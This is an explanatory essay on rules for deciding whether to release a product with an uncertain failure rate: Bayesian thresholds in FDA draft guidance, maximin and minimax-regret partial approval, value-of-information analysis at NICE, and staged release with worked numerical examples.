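In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance that leaves room for the expected-value rule without requiring it. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) says that a Bayesian trial most often succeeds if

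Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the required probability. The draft describes three ways to set a and c. A company can choose them so that an ineffective drug has a fixed chance of passing, typically 2.5%. If the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, the company and the agency can instead read the posterior directly and ask whether, for instance, a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough. They can also choose thresholds that minimise expected loss, counting both the approval of ineffective drugs and the rejection of effective ones, and including safety if they wish.

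A fixed probability threshold can lead to a different decision from the expected-value rule, in either direction. The four-rate posterior gives an 84% chance that the example product is better than break-even, so a 97.5% threshold would keep it off the market despite its expected gain of $5.9 million. Another product might have a 98% chance of failing once in a million uses and a 2% chance of failing once in 100. It would pass the same threshold despite an expected loss of about $30 million a year.

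In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write that the FDA no longer insists on a fixed false-positive rate when the prior contains real information, which they call a major break from the past. The draft gives less concrete advice on success criteria, leaving decisions to individual cases, and they want the criteria agreed in advance. They also warn that companies may choose a favourable prior to build in optimistic assumptions. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, tells companies that they will have to justify their priors and success criteria and show how the trial design performs.

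### High failure rates that the tests can't rule out

The main objection to the expected-value rule is that the mean depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which the data may do little to constrain. The table shows the results for several priors after the same 10,000 clean tests.

| Starting assumption | Mean after the tests, per 100,000 uses | Expected net result of a year's use |
|---|---|---|
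| Lognormal, median 1 in 100,000, interval of four orders of magnitude | 1.6 | gain of $6.8 million |
| Equal weight on the four rates | 2.1 | gain of $5.9 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 5.0 | gain of $1,000 |
| 70% on 1 in 10,000, and 10% on each of the other three rates | 6.0 | loss of $2.0 million |
| Uniform prior | 10.0 | loss of $10 million |

The uniform prior deserves less trust than its neutral appearance suggests. It has the same effect as adding two tests, one of which failed, and that invented failure accounts for the whole estimate. It also puts 99.9% of its weight on failure rates above 1 in 1,000, so the clean record had a chance of only 1 in 10,001 under it, compared with 57% under the four-rate prior. Someone who began with equal weight on the two priors would now give the uniform one less than 0.02%, and the mean would still be 2.1 in 100,000. The FDA draft warns that a prior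 meant to contain no information can put weight on values known to be unlikely and, when data are sparse, strongly affect the estimate.

The tests do much less to offset the prior that puts 70% on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A product with that rate had a 37% chance of passing every test, so someone with good reason to suspect that rate can remain almost as suspicious afterward. If the other three rates share the remaining weight equally, the decision changes once the prior weight on 1 in 10,000 exceeds about 61%.

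An even harder problem is that the tests may have missed some condition of real use. Suppose the developer accepts the four-rate posterior but thinks there is a 5% chance that such a condition raises the true rate to 1 in 1,000. The mean failure rate rises to 7 in 100,000, and the expected gain becomes an expected loss of $3.9 million. A 3% chance would bring the product to break-even. Even unlimited clean tests would raise this break-even chance only to 5% if they left out the same condition. The developer has to estimate the chance of a missed condition from engineering knowledge or the record of similar products.

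Sometimes such a record exists. According to UCSF's *American Course on Drug Development*, the FDA approved Xyntha, a clotting factor for haemophilia, partly using a prior based on safety data from an earlier version. If a prior would have too much influence, the course suggests discounting it, enlarging the trial or making the success criterion stricter. A developer of a new kind of product may have no comparable record.

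Defenders of the rule reply that the decision-maker should report results for a range of priors. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to plan analyses with alternative reasonable priors, and Gelman and colleagues want every prior stated clearly enough for readers to judge its influence. If every reasonable prior leads to the same decision, the choice among them doesn't matter. In the running example the decision does depend on the prior, but reporting the range shows that the disagreement is about how plausible 1 in 10,000 was before the tests and how likely the tests were to miss something. Averaging the results would require weights on the priors, which amount to another prior, so a decision-maker who trusts none of these priors needs a rule that works without probabilities.

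## Limit the worst loss or the largest regret

Someone who trusts none of these priors may still accept a range for the failure rate. In the running example, they would put the rate between 0 and 3 in 10,000 and decline to say which values in between are likelier. A year's use could then bring anything from a gain of $10 million to a loss of $50 million, and the decision has to rest on those two figures.

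The economist Charles Manski has defended this position in a long series of papers. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007), he accepts that a planner could put a probability distribution on the unknown and choose the option with the best average outcome. But he points out that the distribution is itself a claim to knowledge, which the planner may be unable to justify. Drug trials often measure a stand-in such as cholesterol because heart attacks take too long to appear. They enrol only volunteers, some of whom drop out. A larger trial of the same kind would have the same problems, so the data may support only a range of effects.

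### Maximin and the status quo

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. Holding the product back gives zero for certain, while release could lose $50 million, so a developer following the rule holds it back. The developer would do the same with any product whose worst case is worse than the status quo, however large the possible gain. If each use were worth $5.90 instead of $1, a year's use would bring anything from a $1 million loss to a $59 million gain, and maximin would still rule out release.

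If the range ends at the 95% upper bound, maximin leads to the same decisions as the upper-bound rule with break-even as the limit, and both require about 60,000 clean tests. If maximin is instead applied more strictly, to the whole plan before testing starts, no amount of data is enough. Under a plan to release after 10,000 clean tests, a product that fails 3 times in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing them all and being released, for an expected loss of $2.5 million a year, while never releasing loses nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2024) proves that in a broad class of policy choices maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. A developer can't use a rule with that property to decide how much evidence is enough.

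### Ellsberg's urns

Maximin is an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. You choose an urn and a colour, and win a prize if you draw a ball of that colour. Many people prefer the urn with the known proportion, whichever colour they bet on.

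No single probability can justify both preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red, and also for a bet on black, must believe that each colour has less than an even chance in the other urn, but the two chances must add up to one. Holding both preferences therefore conflicts with Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, under which a person acts as if maximising average utility over one probability distribution.

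Ellsberg thought the axioms were at fault. Some people kept their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms, on the grounds that an even chance based on counting balls has better support than one based on ignorance. Howard Raiffa replied that you can remove this difference by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives you an even chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains.

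Raiffa's argument works because the bettor can take either side of the bet. A regulator usually can't, since no available option produces a gain if the product turns out to be dangerous. That makes caution about an unknown failure rate easier to defend than caution about the urn. Caution still forgoes benefits, and it is harder to defend when people can try an unknown option and abandon it after a failure. A regulator can also reduce the stakes by allowing the product for only some users, as minimax regret recommends.

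### Minimax regret and the one-sixth share

Under minimax regret, the decision-maker finds the largest regret each option could bring across the range of possible failure rates, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Econometric theorists of policy choice use this approach more than any other, according to Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026).

If the developer must release to everyone or no one, the largest possible regret is $50 million from releasing and $10 million from holding back, so the developer holds back. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) shows that in such all-or-nothing choices, the rule is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even rate. The midpoint here is 1.5 in 10,000, three times the break-even rate. Although the rule avoids a prior, it leads here to the same decision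 as any prior whose mean is that midpoint.

The answer changes if the developer can release to a share of users. Let S be the value of the status quo, and let L and U be the lowest and highest values the new option could have if everyone used it. The developer gives the new option to a share d. If its value is L, the regret is d(S − L), because that share would have done better without it. If its value is U, the regret is (1 − d)(U − S), because everyone else missed out. Raising d increases one regret and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

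d(S − L) = (1 − d)(U − S)

d = (U − S) / (U − L)

In the example, d is 10/(10 + 50), or one sixth.

| Choice | Net result if the rate is 0 | Net result if the rate is 3 in 10,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | zero | zero | $10 million |
| Release to one sixth | gain of $1.7 million | loss of $8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Release to all | gain of $10 million | loss of $50 million | $50 million |

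When the low end of the range is zero, the share equals the break-even rate divided by the upper end. After n clean tests the upper end is about 3/n, so the share is about n/60,000. It reaches half the market at 30,000 clean tests and all of it at 60,000, which is when the upper-bound rule would first allow any release. With no tests, the range runs from 0 to 1 and the share is 1 in 20,000, or 500 uses a year, which amounts to a small trial.

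The formula assumes that benefit and harm grow in proportion to the share. If a single failure could destroy a whole site, cutting the number of users to a sixth might barely reduce the danger.

*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) restates the result and extends it to cases where the value of the status quo is also uncertain. Suppose holding the product back could be worth anything from a loss of $5 million to a gain of $5 million a year, independently of the product's own value. The developer could then lose at most $55 million by releasing and at most $15 million by holding back, so the share released is 15/(55 + 15), or 21%. Manski argues for the criterion on the grounds that a choice with a small maximum regret is never far from the best one, whatever the truth is.

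### Judging the plan before the tests

The formula treats every rate in the range equally, although a product that fails 3 times in 10,000 had only a 5% chance of producing the clean record. Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which Manski also uses, accounts for such chances by evaluating a plan before the tests are run. For each possible failure rate, the expected regret is the probability that the tests lead to the wrong choice, multiplied by the resulting loss.

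Suppose the developer plans to release to everyone if all 10,000 tests pass. The plan's expected regret is highest at a failure rate of 1.5 in 10,000, where the product has a 22% chance of passing and would lose $20 million a year if released. The expected regret there is about $4.5 million, less than half the $10 million maximum for never releasing. A developer who applies minimax regret before the tests would therefore choose this plan over never releasing, but one who applies it afterwards, to the range from 0 to 3 in 10,000, would hold back. Opocher explains that the calculation made before the tests gives a guarantee about the method of reaching recommendations, not about the quality of any particular recommendation.

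The same calculation shows that a 95% standard can protect much more against releasing bad products than against refusing good ones. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that conventional tests allow a 5% chance of one error and a 10% to 20% chance of the other, regardless of the losses from each. Under the plan that requires 60,000 clean tests, the largest expected regret is $4.2 million a year from refusing good products and about $60,000 from releasing bad ones. A plan that allows no failures in about 17,400 tests would bring both maximums to $1.8 million, leaving aside the cost of testing. A regulator could still prefer the longer plan, but only by giving much more weight to harm from released products than to benefits lost.

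### Changing the share as results arrive

Manski reapplies the formula each year to a new group of patients, using the latest data. In his invented example, patients with a life-threatening disease live an average of 3.5 of the next 5 years on the old treatment. The new drug's true average is 4.3 years, but at first the planner knows only that it lies between 0 and 5.

| Years of data | Possible average on the new drug, in years | Share given the new drug | Largest regret, in years of life | Average years lived by that year's patients |
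|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 3.74 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 1 | 0 | 4.30 |

After one year, 10% of patients on the new drug have died, half the rate under the old treatment, yet the share falls slightly. The calculation doesn't use one year's deaths to predict the next year's, so the good first year affects the result only by limiting what the five-year average can be. Most doctors would take the low death rate as a sign that the drug works, and a prior could express that belief.

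Certainty can also take a long time to reach. In a second example, Manski follows a treatment for a chronic disease over 20 years. If a year of healthy life is worth $10,000, the new treatment is worse than doing nothing by $2,100 per patient. The planner gives it to between 30% and 74% of each year's patients until year 18, when the data rule it out.

### Partial approval of drugs

The FDA normally either approves a drug or refuses it. If it approves a bad drug, later data may expose the mistake. If it refuses a good one, use stops and no more data arrive, so that mistake is often permanent. Manski proposes replacing the single decision with gradual approval:

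1. The company runs the early trials as it does now.
2. The final trials, which usually last about three years, continue until they show the outcomes that matter, such as heart attacks or length of life.
3. Meanwhile, the FDA grants licences to sell up to a fixed quantity for a fixed period. An expert board sets the range of possible effects, and the agency computes the share from it.
4. The company reports new results regularly, perhaps every year, and the agency adjusts the quantity.
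5. When the trials end, the agency approves the drug without limits or prohibits further use.

Revenue from the early sales is meant to make longer trials acceptable to companies. In a shorter version of the proposal, Manski (2009) argues that longer studies could limit problems like those the painkiller Vioxx caused. *Adaptive licensing* (2012) describes a similar approach, with repeated rounds of data gathering and regulatory review.

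In his slides on *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski calls the scheme second-best. Ideally the planner would randomly assign treatments across the whole patient population, which would also produce the best data. Under the licences, who gets the drug would depend on prices, insurers and doctors. Manski also leaves open how the scheme would affect the invention of new drugs.

The blog Healthcare Economist asks why a regulator should limit a drug that helps people, or allow one that may harm them. Manski answers that the limit applies only while nobody knows whether the drug helps or harms. The blog's practical objections are harder to answer. Insurers may not pay for a drug until it has full approval, and longer trials would make drugs more expensive to develop.

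### Who chooses the range, and which options count

The share depends heavily on the upper end of the range. If the developer in the running example used a 90% upper bound instead of a 95% one, the share would rise from 17% to 22%, and with a 99% bound it would fall to 11%. If the tests might have missed a condition that raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, the share would be 5%, however unlikely that condition was.

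Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proves that under common conditions two extreme scenarios determine the minimax-regret decision. In 2015 Britain's National Grid used minimax regret to decide how much electricity capacity to buy for the winter of 2019–20. Of its 19 scenarios, two minor variants determined the result of 47.8 gigawatts. The choice of method made little difference here, since giving all 19 scenarios equal probability led to 48.0 gigawatts. The system operator still uses the method, but according to the Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews its work, it now adds an ad hoc "risk premium", partly because fewer scenarios enter the calculation.

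Manski replies that the range is subjective but need not be arbitrary, because it should come from data combined with plausible theory. In his 2025 paper, he concedes that the formula gives a planner no way to set the range, and he recommends starting with weak assumptions and adding stronger ones in layers. In the running example, assuming nothing about how the tests relate to real use gives a range from 0 to 1 and a share of 1 in 20,000. Adding the assumption that the tests resemble real use raises the share to one sixth. The layers show how much the share depends on that one assumption, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests having independent experts design scenarios, because planners tend to choose ones they are confident they can handle.

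Zachary also objects that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose the developer can only hold back or release to a tenth of users, which would gain $1 million or lose $5 million. The largest regret is $1 million for holding back and $5 million for limited release, so the developer holds back. If full release is added as a third option, the best possible result at a failure rate of zero becomes $10 million, and the largest regret becomes $10 million for holding back and $9 million for limited release. The developer then switches to limited release, even though it rejects the option that was added.

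A defender of minimax regret can say that holding back does forgo more when full release is possible. That is reasonable if the list contains every option actually open to the developer, but the rule's dependence on the list also lets anyone who draws it up influence the result. Maximin avoids this problem but, as Montiel Olea and colleagues note, violates a different axiom of rational choice. Choosing by expected benefit satisfies both axioms but requires a prior.

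### Equal treatment and unseen failures

Partial release gives different treatment to people whose cases look the same. Manski reports that this is controversial when the treatments are for humans, although nobody minds an investor spreading money across several assets. He replies that random assignment gives everyone the same chance beforehand, as jury service and draft lotteries do. In his starkest example, one of two treatments for a fatal epidemic saves everyone who takes it and the other saves no one, but nobody knows which. If everyone gets the same treatment, the whole population might die, while splitting people equally between the two guarantees that half survive. The equal-chance argument only partly applies to the sales licences, because patients with better insurance or more money would be more likely to get the drug.

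The adaptive version also depends on observing what happens to people who receive the new option. Manski notes that the formula still works when some outcomes go unrecorded, but the share may then stay between zero and one indefinitely. Suppose the product in the example has a recorded failure rate of 1 in 50,000, and users report between a tenth and all of the failures. The true rate could then be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000, so full release could bring anything from a gain of $6 million a year to a loss of $30 million. The share is again one sixth, and more use of the product won't change it unless the developer learns how many failures go unreported.

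## Test further while the information is worth its cost

On the fourth view, the developer should continue testing beyond the first 10,000 tests as long as the value of information exceeds the cost of the tests and the delay. Calculating that value requires a prior, so the figures below start from the four-rate posterior, under which releasing now has an expected gain of $5.9 million over a year.

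### The value of perfect information

The expected value of perfect information is what the developer would gain, on average, by learning the true failure rate before choosing, at no cost and with no delay. If V(p) is the net result of a year's use at failure rate p, and holding back gives zero, then

value of perfect information = mean of max(V(p), 0) − max(mean of V(p), 0)

The first term is the average result if the developer could choose separately for each possible rate. The second is the result of the best single choice it can make now.

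Evidence has value only if it could change the decision. The developer would release the product today, and learning that the rate is 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000 would not change that. There is a 16% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000, and learning this would lead the developer to hold back and avoid a $10 million loss. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a $190 million loss, but it is so improbable that avoiding it adds only about $4,000 to the expected value of the information. Perfect information is therefore worth about $1.6 million. No set of tests can be worth more than that, so the developer can reject a $2 million test programme without working out what it might find.

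### The value of 20,000 more tests

The expected value of sample information measures what tests are worth when they leave some doubt, as real tests do. The developer lists the possible test results, updates the posterior for each, and finds the best choice given that posterior. It then averages the expected values of those choices, weighted by the chance of each result, and subtracts the expected value of the best choice without the tests. Here is the calculation for 20,000 further tests.

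| Failures in 20,000 more tests | Chance | Expected net result of a year's use | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | gain of $8.5 million | release |
| One | 12% | gain of $1.4 million | release |
| Two or more | 10% | loss of $8.8 million | hold back |

The decision would change only if the tests produced two or more failures. The tests therefore have a 10% chance of avoiding an average loss of $8.8 million, which makes them worth about $0.9 million.

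Delay takes away much of that. If the tests use up one month of a one-year horizon, the developer loses a twelfth of the expected gain from choosing well. It can then expect $6.2 million, about $0.35 million more than if it released at once, so the tests are worth running if they cost less than about $17 each. With a delay of more than seven weeks, testing would be worse than releasing at once even if the tests were free.

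A larger programme would give better information but could still be a worse choice. The information from another 100,000 tests would be worth $1.57 million, almost as much as perfect information. At 20,000 tests a month, the tests would take five months, and the developer would end up $1.5 million worse off than if it had released immediately.

Whether further testing is worth its cost depends on how much the product will be used. If people were going to use it for five years, a month of testing would bring a net gain of $4.0 million and five months would bring $4.8 million, before the cost of the tests. If they used it a tenth as often, these gains would be a tenth as large, but the tests would cost the same. A product with few users may therefore not justify tests that a popular one would, even if both have the same posterior.

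### Wide intervals with no information value

If each failure in the example cost $500 instead of $20,000, the break-even rate would be 1 in 500. All four possible rates would be below it, so the developer would release the product whichever was true. If each failure cost $2 million, all four would be above the break-even rate, and the developer would not release the product. Perfect information would be worth nothing in either case, even though the possible rates would still span a factor of 1,000. At about $48,000 per failure, the expected result of release would be zero, and perfect information would be worth $6.2 million.

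*Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (Heaps and Gavan, 2026) gives a real example, an Irish analysis of a lymphoma treatment made from patients' own modified immune cells. The main evidence was a trial of 115 patients with no comparison group. At its list price of about €302,000, the treatment had no chance of being worth its cost to the health service, and perfect information was worth €0. When the analysts lowered only the price, until the treatment was just worth buying, perfect information became worth about €4.0 million over ten years because it could now change the decision.

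Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, found a similar result for omalizumab, a drug for children with severe asthma. The drug cost about £94,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in poorer health. NICE's limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Further evidence had no value for the main group of patients, but NICE's guidance recommended another trial.

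### Irrecoverable costs and the value of waiting

The calculations so far assume that a released product stays on sale for the whole period. Usually a developer can withdraw it, so the case for waiting depends on what withdrawal can't undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify an irreversible choice if better information will arrive later. Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that no one could restore after developing it, so leaving it alone for a year kept open the choice between developing and preserving it.

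Suppose the true failure rate in the running example will become known in a month, whether or not the product is on sale. The table gives the expected net result over the year.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the product at no cost | $7.4 million | $6.9 million |
| It can withdraw the product, but release requires $5 million of equipment it can't resell | $2.4 million | $2.7 million |
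| It can't withdraw the product | $5.9 million | $6.9 million |

In the first case, waiting only gives up a month's expected gain of $0.49 million. In the second, it also offers a 16% chance of never having to buy the equipment. Waiting is better when

chance that the news would lead to withdrawal × irrecoverable cost > expected gain given up by waiting

which here means an irrecoverable cost above $3.0 million. Release with $5 million of equipment has a positive expected result, so the expected-value rule would allow it if the only alternative were never to release. Waiting is better still.

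*Coverage with evidence development, only in research, risk sharing or patient access* (Walker, Sculpher and colleagues, 2012) lists irrecoverable costs besides equipment: staff training, the expense of changing established medical practice, and political pressure to keep paying for a treatment once patients have it. Waiting can also do irrecoverable harm if patients die or their disease progresses before the evidence arrives.

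### Four decisions and seven questions

Claxton and colleagues developed a framework for applying these ideas at NICE, which decides whether Britain's National Health Service (NHS) should pay for treatments. It has four possible outcomes:

- **Approve:** all eligible patients can have the treatment.
- **Approve with research:** all eligible patients can have it while a study collects more evidence.
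- **Use only in research:** only patients in a suitable study can have it.
- **Reject:** the NHS doesn't pay for it.

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, set out seven questions for choosing among them:

1. Does the treatment's expected health gain exceed the health that other patients would lose because the NHS spent the money on it?
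2. Does approval involve significant irrecoverable costs?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Can the research take place if NICE approves the treatment? For a treatment that fails the first question, can it take place without approval?
5. Will other doubts resolve with time, for example when a patent expires and the price falls?
6. Do the benefits of research exceed its costs, given how long it will take and how much doubt it will remove?
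7. Do the benefits of approval exceed its costs, including any research it prevents and any money it commits for good?

Some answers make later questions unnecessary. If more research isn't worthwhile and there are no significant irrecoverable costs, the answer to the first question is enough to decide whether to approve or reject.

A treatment can pass the first question and still not win approval, for two reasons. First, approval may prevent the research. Doctors may consider it unethical to randomly assign patients to go without an approved treatment, patients have little reason to join such a trial, and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for it. Second, the treatment may have irrecoverable costs, which can justify withholding approval even when the research could continue afterward.

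Conversely, a treatment that fails the first question may still deserve approval with research if the evidence needed, such as data on rare side effects, can come only from widespread use and is worth more than the expected loss.

Lowering a treatment's price makes approval more attractive and usually makes further evidence less valuable. But Claxton and colleagues point out that even a free treatment may need more research if it might not work or might harm patients.

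### A treatment for angina

Their clearest case is external counterpulsation, a non-invasive treatment for long-term chest pain caused by heart disease. It cost £4,744 per patient and added an estimated 0.245 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Spending the same money elsewhere in the NHS would have produced about 0.237 QALYs, so the treatment was only just worth buying.

That estimate was very uncertain. One randomised trial had found better quality of life at 12 months, and the researchers asked five clinical experts how long the benefit would last. In the resulting model, the treatment had only a 43% chance of being worth its cost. The average net benefit was still positive because the gains tended to be larger than the losses. Over ten years of use, approval would add an expected 1,405 QALYs, while perfect information would add 9,287, equivalent to £186 million of NHS spending. A trial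 would cost between £1.5 million and £10 million. Most of the value would come from measuring the first year's benefit more precisely, so a study with one year of follow-up would be more useful than a longer one that reported later.

The machines accounted for £170 million of upfront spending, or 19% of the total cost, and the NHS couldn't recover that money if it stopped using them. On average, a patient's health gains would take 14 years to make up for the initial cost. Because the condition was chronic, many patients could wait for the treatment and still benefit.

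| Decision | Expected gain over rejection if research reports after 3 years | If it reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,405 QALYs | 1,405 QALYs |
| Approve with research | 3,982 QALYs | 2,434 QALYs |
| Use only in research | 7,596 QALYs | 4,012 QALYs |

These figures leave out the cost of the research, but even £10 million would equal only 500 QALYs. Restricting the treatment to research was better than approval with research as long as the study reported within about nine years.

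Claxton and colleagues concluded instead that approval was the better choice for clopidogrel, a drug for patients with acute heart problems. A patient who needs it now can't wait years for a trial, but the necessary trial probably couldn't take place after approval. Restricting the drug to research would gain about 1,300 QALYs over approval if the results came in two years, but lose 4,700 if they took seven. The two options were equal at about three years, assuming the trial was certain to finish. With only a 50% chance of finishing, even a one-year trial wouldn't justify the restriction.

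### Holding back a treatment that probably helps

Restricting a treatment to research can deny current patients something doctors already believe is better, so that future patients benefit from the evidence. Medical ethics normally requires a randomised trial to start from real doubt about which treatment works better. Claxton and colleagues reply that the doubt that matters to a payer is whether the treatment works well enough to justify what other patients lose. They add that people outside the study still get standard care, and that some of today's patients will live to benefit from the results.

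The reply is reasonable when the treatment would otherwise be rejected, since the study then gives it to some patients who would not have received it. The reply is weaker when the treatment would otherwise be approved, because some patients are then worse off than they could have been. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight future patients should have, which a value-of-information calculation can't determine.

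### Different priors and missing failures

A developer that distrusts its prior also has reason to distrust a value of information calculated from it, so the table repeats the calculation for the five priors compared earlier. The last column accounts for a month's delay but not for the cost of the tests.

| Starting assumption | Choice without more tests | Value of perfect information | Value of 20,000 tests | Net gain after a month's delay |
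|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | release | $0.7 million | $0.4 million | loss of $0.2 million |
| Equal weight on the four rates | release | $1.6 million | $0.9 million | $0.35 million |
| Jeffreys prior | almost indifferent | $4.8 million | $3.8 million | $3.5 million |
| 70% on 1 in 10,000 | hold back | $3.8 million | $2.7 million | $2.5 million |
| Uniform prior | hold back | $2.1 million | $1.1 million | $1.0 million |

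The value of the tests varies almost ninefold depending on the prior. Still, under four of the five priors, a month of testing is worthwhile if the tests are cheap enough, even though those four don't all lead to the same decision without it. People who can't agree on release may therefore agree to test first, but they may still disagree about how to act on the results. After one failure, someone using the equal-weight prior would release the product and someone using the uniform prior would not.

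A more serious problem is a kind of failure that the tests can't reveal. The developer described earlier gives a 5% chance that the tests missed some condition of real use that raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000. Given that chance, release has an expected loss of $3.9 million, and perfect information is worth $7.1 million. But 20,000 more tests of the same kind are worth nothing, because release would still have an expected loss of $1.4 million even if all of them passed. Finding out whether the missed condition exists would be worth about $5.6 million, so the developer should look for that condition instead of repeating the tests.

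The calculation includes only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of and given a probability. It may therefore lead to a release when a search for new kinds of failure would have been worth the delay.

### Use by payers and regulators

Health services often pay for a treatment on condition that someone collects more evidence, but they seldom calculate what that evidence is worth. *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe* (Drummond, Federici and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with decision-makers in 22 countries. Seven countries had such programmes for devices, with 78 schemes between them, and most of the seven showed no sign of having formally compared the costs and benefits of their options. Only England, the Netherlands and Belgium had built the economic models needed for a full analysis. National programmes also tended to offer either approval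 with research or use only in research, rather than choosing between them for each device.

Drummond and colleagues report that people find the method complex, hard to interpret and slow to compute, and think it misses important uncertainties. Newer statistical techniques have made the computing easier, but they still need a full model with a probability distribution for every uncertain input. The method has rarely been used for cell therapies, although calls for more data are common there. Heaps and Gavan searched the literature up to May 2025 and found only three analyses, all of which estimated the value of perfect information but not the value of a particular study.

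NICE has expanded conditional access. In a December 2024 board paper, it said it could recommend promising devices and digital products for early use while evidence was still coming in, provided the risks were manageable. *NICE's new methods*, a critique of changes introduced in 2022, objects that committees may now accept more uncertainty about innovative treatments. Conditional access depends on the promised research taking place. In *Informing a decision framework*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) warned that NICE had no credible way to enforce this, since withdrawing a treatment only because a study hadn't happened would seem unethical.

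These examples all concern payers. Licensing agencies seldom decide this way. They usually set a standard of evidence, and the company decides how much testing to pay for in order to meet it. Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, which includes the harm of delay, is only a proposal for how the FDA could set its standards.

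## Release in stages and learn from use

In the running example, more testing means the developer loses a month or more of benefits, and it can't reveal failures that occur only in conditions the tests leave out. On the fifth view, the developer releases in stages and gathers evidence from use at each stage. Manski's partial approval of drugs is one version of this.

### When an uncertain risk is better than a known one

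Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that if you can change your choice later, you should prefer an uncertain risk to a well-established one with the same average. In their example, mentioned earlier, a patient chooses between a treatment known to work half the time and one whose success rate is unknown, with every rate equally likely. The unknown treatment also works half the time on average, so the expected result in the first period is the same with either.

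The difference comes in the second period. If the unknown treatment worked the first time, its expected success rate rises to two thirds and the patient stays on it. If it failed, its expected rate falls to one third and the patient switches to the known treatment. The expected number of healthy periods is

½ × (1 + ⅔) + ½ × (0 + ½) ≈ 1.08

which the paper rounds to 1.085, against 1 for a patient who takes the known treatment twice. The advantage depends on having a lot to learn. If the patient already knew of 100 successes in 200 cases, one more result would barely change the estimate, and the expected total would be only 1.001.

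The same reasoning applies to a regulator that can withdraw a drug. Suppose a side effect could harm 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% of patients, with an expected rate of 1% and a 10% chance that the rate is 5% or more. The regulator will eventually learn the rate and withdraw the drug if it is 5% or more. Until then, patients face the same average risk as with a drug known to harm 1%. Afterwards they are better off, because the average rate for a drug that stays on sale is about 0.28%. Viscusi and Zeckhauser conclude that an agency that hardly ever withdraws a drug is almost certainly too strict.

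Companies and regulators have reasons to prefer the known risk anyway. A company may lose its product and face lawsuits, and a regulator may be criticized for approving it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report a survey in which 91 US state judges chose which of two contrast agents for CAT scans a company should sell. The old one killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to 1 in 50,000. Most of the judges (57%) chose the old one, mainly because they expected it would bring less legal liability.

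Staged release also raises an ethical objection, because the people who supply the information may not benefit from it. In another of the paper's examples, an established drug scores 70 on a scale combining safety and effectiveness, and a new one is equally likely to score 58 or 80. The first patient to try the new drug can expect 69, one point less than with the old drug. The second patient can see the result, choose the better drug, and so expect 75. Medical ethics generally forbids giving the first patient the worse option for the second patient's sake. The objection is weaker when early users expect to gain themselves, or when they know the risk and volunteer.

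### Sizing a stage and deciding when to stop

One way to size a stage is to set a limit on its losses and divide that limit by the expected net loss per use at the upper confidence bound on the failure rate. In the example, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. At that rate, each use causes $6 of harm on average and brings $1 of benefit, a net loss of $5. A limit of $500,000 therefore allows 100,000 uses. Releasing to everyone for a year could lose $50 million at the same rate.

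The developer also needs a rule for when to withdraw the product. Under the four-rate posterior, four failures in 100,000 uses would put the mean failure rate at 4.0 in 100,000, just below break-even, and five would put it at 8.5 in 100,000. So the developer should withdraw the product at the fifth failure. The table shows how well that rule works when the developer hears of every failure and when users report only a tenth of them.

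| True failure rate | Net result if all 100,000 uses take place | Chance of a fifth failure | Chance of a fifth report if users report a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | gain of $80,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 20,000 | zero | 56% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | loss of $100,000 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 3 in 10,000 | loss of $500,000 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | loss of $1.9 million | over 99.9% | 97% |

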